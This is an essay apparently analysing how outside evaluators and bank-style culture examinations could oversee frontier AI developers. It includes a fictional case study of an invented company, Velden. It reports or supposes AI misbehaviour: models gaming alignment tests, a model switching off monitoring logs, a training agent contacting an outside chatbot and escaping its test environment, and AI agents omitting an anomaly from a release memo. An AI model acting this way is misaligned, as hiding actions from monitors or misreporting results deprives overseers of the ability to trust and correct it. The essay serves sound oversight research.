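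Outside evaluators can publish their findings, which bank examiners mostly cannot. A critical report could drive away a developer's customers or prompt legislators to act against it. But publicity is poorly suited to examining culture, because people speak less freely to someone who publishes. A bank supervisor can promise a nervous manager confidentiality and still put pressure on the bank afterwards, whereas an evaluator who keeps the conversation secret gives up the only pressure it has.

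Hill also objects that frontier AI has no equivalent of the legal framework bank examiners work within, which defines what banks may not do and what follows from a serious finding. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and that a model that does well on alignment tests may only have learned to game them. Giving evaluators more power would not solve this and would make their mistakes more damaging. Companies would also have better grounds for disputing a finding than a bank with a capital shortfall has.

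### Is METR independent enough?

The harshest criticism came four days after Amodei's proposal. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it lacks independence, staff and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

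METR's funding is harder to assess. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but companies give it access and tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models. Gyges replies that tokens are worth money. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation that Coefficient Giving financed. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, where its former chief executive now works. Gyges suspects there was a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits having no proof.

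Bank examiners also depend on the industry's money, since fees from the banks it supervises largely fund the OCC. But a bank can't withhold its fee to punish a harsh finding, while an AI company can stop giving evaluators tokens or access. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, calls the access "permanent", which is slightly too strong because Anthropic volunteered it and no law stops the company from ending it.

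METR's best defence is its published reviews. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's claims about the risks of automating its own research. It thought a staff survey that Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about overall risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

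An evaluator that was only trying to please Anthropic would not have published either criticism. But cultural capture can also affect which questions people think to ask, and a record of tough answers doesn't show whether it has. Two groups of AI researchers who socialise together might argue fiercely about a survey's sample size and never ask whether the chief executive listens to other people.

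Deborah Raji, who studies algorithm audits at the University of California, Berkeley, shares some of Gyges's worries and adds that METR has hardly any obligation to rotate. According to 凤凰网, Raji credited METR with being open about its contract to investigate the Hugging Face incident, but said the contract also showed how much OpenAI controlled the scope. Raji calls an audit without consequences "audit washing", and wants a body independent of the companies to decide who is qualified, what they may examine and who must receive their findings.

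Staff also move between AI companies and outside evaluators. A former Anthropic researcher recently joined METR to work on embedded assessment. Such people know where to look, which is valuable in a field with few experts, but they may also have friends at their former employer and feel loyal to it. OpenAI's protocols for its pilot include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

Gyges notes that METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR used two and a half people to assess Anthropic's research speed. The Federal Reserve's teams at the largest bank holding companies were six to eight times as big. METR needed fewer people because it was answering one question, but a team that small could not supervise a whole company. Money should be less of an obstacle than it was, since METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

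Anthropic doesn't claim that the evaluators it invites are enough. Its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, told a conference in September that AI companies could not rely on an honour code or check their own homework, and that Anthropic wanted to work out a solution with government.

### Whether anyone is examining culture

Apollo's case for embedding evaluators is the closest to DNB's reasons for entering the boardroom. Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the "procedures, controls, and norms" around a model, such as whether a company's monitors cover everything it runs and how the company responds when they find something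 worrying.

But the specific questions evaluators set out to answer mostly leave out the norms. Apollo's four questions at OpenAI are all about models and the tools used to monitor them: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it.

METR's work has been broader. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed companies instead of particular models, in an exercise designed to be repeated periodically. Participating companies supplied non-public information about how they used AI internally and monitored it. METR has also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and three weeks attacking OpenAI's, and found new vulnerabilities both times. These tests can show that a monitor misses a misbehaving agent, but they don't examine whether a tired engineer would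 dismiss a correct alert or a manager would tell the engineer to.

The published scopes and reports contain three things that a culture examiner would recognise.

METR conducted about fifteen interviews at Anthropic, not far short of the 20 to 25 that DNB conducts at a large bank. METR used them to find out how much AI was speeding up research, while DNB asks how people disagree with their boss. The choice of questions is therefore a bigger obstacle than the number of interviews, and METR could add questions about dissent without much extra time.

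Apollo will see monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and records of when OpenAI intervened in training. An assessor could use these to follow one warning from the first alert to the final decision, as the Commonwealth Bank panel did with the auditors' Red reports, but Apollo plans to use them to learn what the models did.

METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a difference between them. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

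The wording may be innocent, since 1.97 is less than two and companies simplify for the public. A culture examiner would ask how the sentence came to be written, whether anyone suggested "about two", and whether the people who preferred the lower description knew that a higher one might trigger an early-warning threshold. METR examined whether the claim was accurate, which is the right place to begin, but an examiner would learn more about how Anthropic handles unwelcome numbers from the drafts and the people who argued over them.

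The published terms don't provide for evaluators to attend meetings where leaders decide whether to release a model. METR's employee-like access might get its staff into some of these meetings at Anthropic, though ordinary employees don't attend executive meetings. The published scopes also don't include an anonymous staff survey, a review of overdue safety work, or a check on what happened to people who objected to a launch. These omissions aren't surprising, since the assessors' expertise is in AI systems and nobody asked them to study management.

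Even if an evaluator did ask, OpenAI's terms would limit what it could publish. Suppose ten researchers told Apollo that they had stopped raising safety concerns because managers resented it. Apollo could not publish this unless OpenAI attested to it or other evidence established it, and fear of speaking up is rarely documented. The rule protects OpenAI from rumour. DNB also wants several kinds of evidence before it accepts a conclusion, but it doesn't need the bank's agreement to use what employees have said.

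The list of approved employees is a bigger problem. Someone with a complaint about a senior manager is unlikely to volunteer if the assessor must involve the company first. Without access to Slack, assessors would also miss exchanges like the email in which a Commonwealth Bank executive learned that a neglected responsibility had been theirs.

### What new laws would change

Several proposals in the United States would strengthen evaluators' position. The FRONTIER bill, described earlier, would require independent audits. Anthropic's June 2026 framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require large developers to hire at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the company's tests and risk reports. The framework would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations by companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than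 $1 billion on AI research and development. The government, not the evaluator, could block a dangerous deployment.

The technology news site The Decoder adds that the evaluator would not be allowed to have financial ties to the developer. Under that rule, it would matter a good deal whether METR's free tokens count as a financial tie. Anthropic also proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, to stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. That would answer part of Hill's and Raji's criticism, because a developer that no longer chooses its evaluator can't quietly replace a difficult one.

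Anthropic also said Congress should not override state laws unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as this framework. That would leave states free to set their own requirements for evaluators in the meantime.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further in November and listed embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. If Congress adopted that principle, AI developers could no longer end evaluators' access at will, which would remove the most obvious difference between their position and a bank's.

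Evaluators inside the company would still not have the power to act themselves. A bank examiner who hears something worrying can ask their own agency to escalate, in small steps if necessary. Under Anthropic's framework, an evaluator could publish a concern, but the government could block a deployment only if the model posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm. If a board had stopped listening to its safety staff, that alone would probably not meet the test.

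## What a culture examination of an AI developer would look like

This section uses a fictional example to show what a culture examiner would do that the embedded evaluators don't. Velden is an imaginary AI developer with 2,000 employees, and all the details about its staff, tests and meetings are invented. The other companies and the rules mentioned are real.

### A late and ambiguous result

Velden decides on releases much as OpenAI does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, employee use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains that a model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject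 its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

An examiner can learn from a published process like this whom to interview and when somebody could have objected. But the process could look the same on paper whether leaders always follow their advisory group or always ignore it.

Velden plans to release a new model on a Monday. On the Tuesday before, a junior researcher finishes testing whether the model hides its actions from the software that monitors it. The new model switched off a log in 4 of 500 runs, while its predecessor never did so in 500. The cause could be concealment, a faulty tool or chance. If both models did this equally often, all four cases would come from the new one about 6% of the time. Running each model 5,000 times would probably show whether the new one does it more often, but that would take ten days, and the release meeting is on Friday.

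OpenAI faced an uncertain result in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, might meet the company's highest threshold for dangerous hacking ability. OpenAI ran more evaluations and concluded two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, that the model did meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. An examiner should count this response in the company's favour. But it came just after the Hugging Face incident, so it doesn't show how managers handle a doubtful result when nobody outside is paying attention.

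### The team and the timetable

We assume a team of six: two organisational psychologists, two researchers who know how to test models, an experienced supervisor from banking or nuclear power, and an investigator who is good with records. We also assume that the examination takes 14 weeks and that the release falls in week 8. Nobody has tested either assumption on an AI company, and the nearest guide is the 12 weeks DNB allows between its opening meeting and final report.

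| Weeks | Step | What the team does at Velden |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Documents | Traces every late safety concern in the last four releases |
| 3–4 | Survey | Sends 30 statements to all employees, who reply anonymously |
| 4–7 | Interviews | Talks to 32 people, junior researchers first and directors last |
| 8 | Observation | Watches the release meeting |
| 9–10 | Comparison | Checks Velden's public safety report against its internal records |
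| 11–14 | Feedback | Discusses first impressions, corrects mistakes and reports to the board |
| About six months later | Follow-up | Examines the next major release |

The work comes to 84 person-weeks, or about 19 person-months. That is less time than Apollo plans to spend at OpenAI, so the workload is not outlandish. Access would be harder to get, because the team needs staff messages, personnel records and private conversations with employees the company has not chosen.

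### From the files to the meeting room

The examiners start with Velden's records of past decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to writing down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what might later undermine that justification. Velden has the same rule, so the examiners compare the dates of its justifications with the dates of its releases. Two of the last four justifications were written the day after the release. The files also contain 11 safety concerns that staff raised in the two weeks before a release. Six led to extra monitoring, and none changed a release date.

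Whether a safety objection has ever delayed a launch is one of the most useful things an examiner can find out, because a company gives something up when it delays. An examiner would find at least one case at OpenAI. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* is about a model that the company held back over safety concerns. But a halt that makes the news is weaker evidence of ordinary habits than a one-week delay that outsiders never heard about.

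The survey follows the 30-statement format in DNB's 2013 brochure *Methods for supervising behaviour and culture*. At Velden, 88% of respondents say they are comfortable raising a safety concern, but only 41% think that doing so could change a release date. Among the 60 people who test models, 23% think so. The inquiry into Commonwealth Bank found a similar gap. Another statement asks whether people who object to a release do as well at the company afterwards as people who don't. The examiners publish no result for a group smaller than ten, so managers can't work out who gave which answer.

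In the interviews, the examiners ask everyone about the most serious concern raised shortly before the previous release: when they heard about it, who told them, and what they did. By comparing the answers, the examiners learn that the concern reached a team leader in two hours but took nine days to reach an executive who could have postponed the launch. DNB asks directors whether their board has ever let an opportunity go because it conflicted with the firm's values. The examiners adapt this question by requiring Velden's directors to name an occasion when they let a competitor release first.

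The interviews should also establish who makes decisions in practice. OpenAI employees told reporters that its president and its chief information security officer make many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that its chief executive is not deeply involved, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). An examiner who focused only on the chief executive could therefore miss many important decisions.

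OpenAI's records show why it is important to measure carefully how long a warning takes to lead to action. On 20 September an AI agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that a monitor detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but culture mostly affects how long it takes somebody to give that order.

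A warning can also promptly reach people with the power to act and still achieve nothing. Months before the Hugging Face incident, two OpenAI employees emailed executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). An examiner should therefore record what the recipient did, as well as how long the warning took to arrive.

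Velden's release meeting lasts 50 minutes, with 35 spent on launch plans and seven on the late result. The chief executive begins by saying the result is probably a fault in the logging tool. The head of testing, who asked for ten more days on Wednesday, now says extra monitoring will be enough. Two other members of the advisory group agree, and the junior researcher who ran the test isn't in the room. Nobody says what result would justify a delay. The group recommends releasing the model on time, and the company's leaders approve.

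The examining psychologists write down who speaks, in what order, and who changes position after whom, but they don't join in. If they think they have just watched a dangerous decision, their report will come too late, because it won't be ready until six weeks after the launch. They therefore need an arrangement, agreed in advance, for passing such a concern the same day to officials who can judge the model and act.

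After the release, Velden's public safety report mentions "no statistically significant increase" in concealment. That is true, but the report omits that all four cases came from the new model and that Velden decided against a larger test. Real disclosures are worth checking for similar omissions. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from 20 members of Congress, who complain that OpenAI's August reply to earlier questions did not mention the two employees' warnings. OpenAI lets any employee propose an incident for public disclosure, and its advisory group settles disagreements. An examiner could compare the proposals with what the company published.

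The feedback to Velden's leaders should describe behaviour, such as "you gave your view before asking for objections", because a chief executive can change that at the next meeting. Telling them "your culture is deferential" invites an argument about the word. The examiners must also protect the people who talked to them. Velden has only one head of testing, who would be easy to identify, so the examiners can use what that person said in the meeting but not in an interview.

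The examiners suggest that whoever ran a test should present the results, that the chief executive should speak last, and that Velden should decide before each test what result would postpone a launch. At the next release, they check whether Velden has done these things and what happened to any concerns raised late. More delays wouldn't necessarily mean a better culture, since the next model might have fewer problems.

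### Two innocent explanations

People at Velden seem afraid to disagree with the chief executive, but the quiet meeting, the change of mind and the absence of delays could all have innocent causes.

The real argument may have taken place before Friday. Engineers may have worked through Wednesday night and traced three of the four cases to a faulty tool, which would have given the head of testing a good reason to back down. Or Velden may deal with serious objections much earlier, by keeping unsafe models in research until someone has fixed them. Only minor concerns would then remain in the last fortnight, and few of those should delay anything.

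| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Staff fear the cost of dissent | The head of testing softened written advice although no new evidence had arrived; people who objected to past releases lost projects or bonuses |
| The argument came before the meeting | Dated messages show open disagreement, and engineers finished their analysis before the chief executive gave an opinion |
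| Objections take effect earlier | Records show models that stayed in research, or unannounced launch dates that moved, because of a safety concern |

More than one of these can be true. Even a proper argument before the meeting may be a bad sign, because DNB lists it as poor practice for a board to decide everything in small groups and leave some members out. So the examiners should check whether the junior researcher took part on Wednesday night. If the records don't settle the matter, they should report the pattern and say that they can't explain it.

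OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn is a real case in which the two sides disagree about the reason. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three believe they were fired for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they broke its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny acting outside their jobs and say the company was still working out its policies when they helped investigate the Hugging Face incident.

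Someone with access to personnel files could check whether the rules existed in writing at the time, and whether employees who broke them without raising safety concerns kept their jobs. The members of Congress asked OpenAI a similar question when they asked whether it had fired anyone else for speaking up. Karl Koch, whose organisation supports AI whistleblowers, regards the dismissals as evidence against letting AI companies police themselves (Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). That argument doesn't depend entirely on which side is right, because outsiders currently have little except the two sides' statements.

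A culture examiner could learn something useful without settling the dispute. OpenAI may have had good grounds for all three dismissals and still have frightened its other employees, especially if they don't know what they can be dismissed for. Korbak and colleagues say their former coworkers are now afraid to speak. The examiner could test this with an anonymous survey, preferably comparing the answers with ones from before the dismissals.

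### The standards available today

Measure 8.3 of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the closest thing to an official standard. Under the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise to "promote a healthy risk culture" and to ensure that the people responsible for managing severe risks take a "reasoned and balanced approach". The measure lists seven example indicators, and Velden would do rather well on them.

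| Indicator in the Code, shortened | Velden's position |
|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the company's safety framework | The chief executive presents it to all staff every year |
| Staff can communicate clearly and challenge decisions | They can in principle; nobody did at the meeting |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Testers report to the head of product |
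| Anonymous surveys find staff comfortable raising concerns, aware of how to do so and familiar with the framework | 88% are comfortable, and most know the procedure |
| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately | Staff raised 11 late concerns, and six led to extra monitoring |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year | It sends an email |
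| The company doesn't retaliate against people who give information on severe risks to authorities | Examiners found no such case |

The Code sets no minimum for any of these. Its glossary doesn't define "healthy risk culture", and it offers the indicators only as examples joined by "and/or", so a company could argue that it needs just some of them. "Appropriate" measures can include best practice, which the glossary defines as whatever AI companies accept as working best. If the industry had weak habits, a company with the same habits could claim to meet the standard. The wording on retaliation also doesn't mention people who talk privately to an outside evaluator, which is one of the issues in the OpenAI dispute.

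Measure 8.3 has some legal support, but not much. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing is voluntary and that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It also says that the European Commission could enforce the Act's rules on these models from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, obtaining access to models or ordering recalls. Signatories also agree to keep track of key decisions about severe risks and to show officials the evidence on request. An official could use that evidence to reconstruct a release decision, but Measure 8.3 doesn't entitle anyone to watch the meeting where the decision is made.

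A company's own promises are often more precise. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes treating models as over a danger threshold when the company could not rule out that they were. If Velden had adopted that as a rule for concealment, its leaders would have broken it on Friday. The framework also says that deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold involves "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and it would be very hard to show that someone had failed to make one. The document is also OpenAI's public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code, but it doesn't mention risk culture.

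Other standards are still immature. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, some of them about governance, but a company can score well without its staff following the framework. In September OpenAI said that no major reinforcement-learning run should continue without structured safety documentation, while OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as an aspiration. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds no stable scientific consensus to build standards on. For now, an examiner would probably do best to hold a company to its own specific commitments and, like DNB, ask whether a habit creates risk.

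### A founder who controls the board

Suppose that Velden's founder is also its chief executive and holds 60% of the votes. Examiners using the bank method would notice the problem quickly. DNB's brochure describes a chairman who dominates decisions while other members follow, and an observer could see this in a single meeting. But examiners would discover the founder's control even sooner by reading the company's articles of association, and they wouldn't need psychologists to do it.

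Examiners would also find out whether anybody can change the founder's mind. Voting rights don't settle this, because some founders with complete control listen carefully and some boards with equal votes defer to one person. Examiners could ask each director for the last decision that the founder reversed after an objection, then look for it in the records.

The method is much less useful for fixing the problem. Feedback depends on a board that can insist on changes, but here the founder can replace any director who does so. A supervisor would need power over the company itself, such as the authority to delay a release until an independent reviewer had examined the safety evidence.

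### A sincere mission and no habit of challenge

Now suppose that Velden's founders started the company because they feared dangerous AI, and that most employees joined for the same reason. In the survey, 96% say, and sincerely believe, that the company puts safety first. But they also believe that a less careful competitor will win if Velden falls behind, so a colleague who wants to delay a launch seems to them to be arguing against safety.

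DNB describes boards that feel invulnerable, have few doubts about their course and underestimate the risks they do acknowledge. Interviews would have a better chance of revealing this attitude at an AI developer than a survey about commitment to safety, which would miss it, or documents full of careful language about risk, which might make it harder to see. Examiners could ask people to name a release they had opposed, or a danger the company had once misjudged. If 32 people struggled to name one, that would be some evidence of this attitude.

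One decent test seems less necessary for banks than for AI developers. Examiners could write up one of Velden's past launch decisions, change the identifying details, attribute it to a competitor and ask Velden's staff whether the launch was justified. If staff condemned a decision that they had defended as Velden's own, they would be using the company's mission to excuse risks that they could otherwise recognise.

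The bank method would probably notice the problem, unless the examiners also came to believe that Velden had to stay ahead of reckless competitors.

### A decision prepared by AI agents

In the last variation, AI agents run the tests, investigate odd results and write a two-page recommendation. They attribute the four missing logs to a faulty tool and don't mention them in the recommendation. Velden's leaders read it, ask a few sensible questions and approve the release in 15 minutes.

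The bank method would probably miss this. DNB's examiners look for preparatory memos with a risk analysis and clear options, and the agents' memo would be better than most. The meeting would be calm, and everybody would take part. They would defer to the memo rather than to the chief executive, which would look to the examiners like good preparation.

The brochure does include the right question, which is whether a board bases its decisions on accurate and reliable information. To answer it at Velden, the psychologists would need their technical colleagues to sample the raw test results and see which ones reached the memo. Those colleagues could also rerun the preparation of a past release with 20 known problems planted in the data. If the agents tended to leave out one problem in ten, the exercise would have an 88% chance of exposing at least one omission. The agents might recognise the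 exercise and behave better than usual, so the examiners would still need to check real cases.

Examiners can also study how often people open the results underlying the agents' advice, who is allowed to reject a recommendation, and when someone last did. But there may be too much work to examine. 日本時事新聞 mentions a team of 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on one mathematical problem, Navier–Stokes. If a release were prepared on that scale, most steps would have no people behind them for an examiner to interview.
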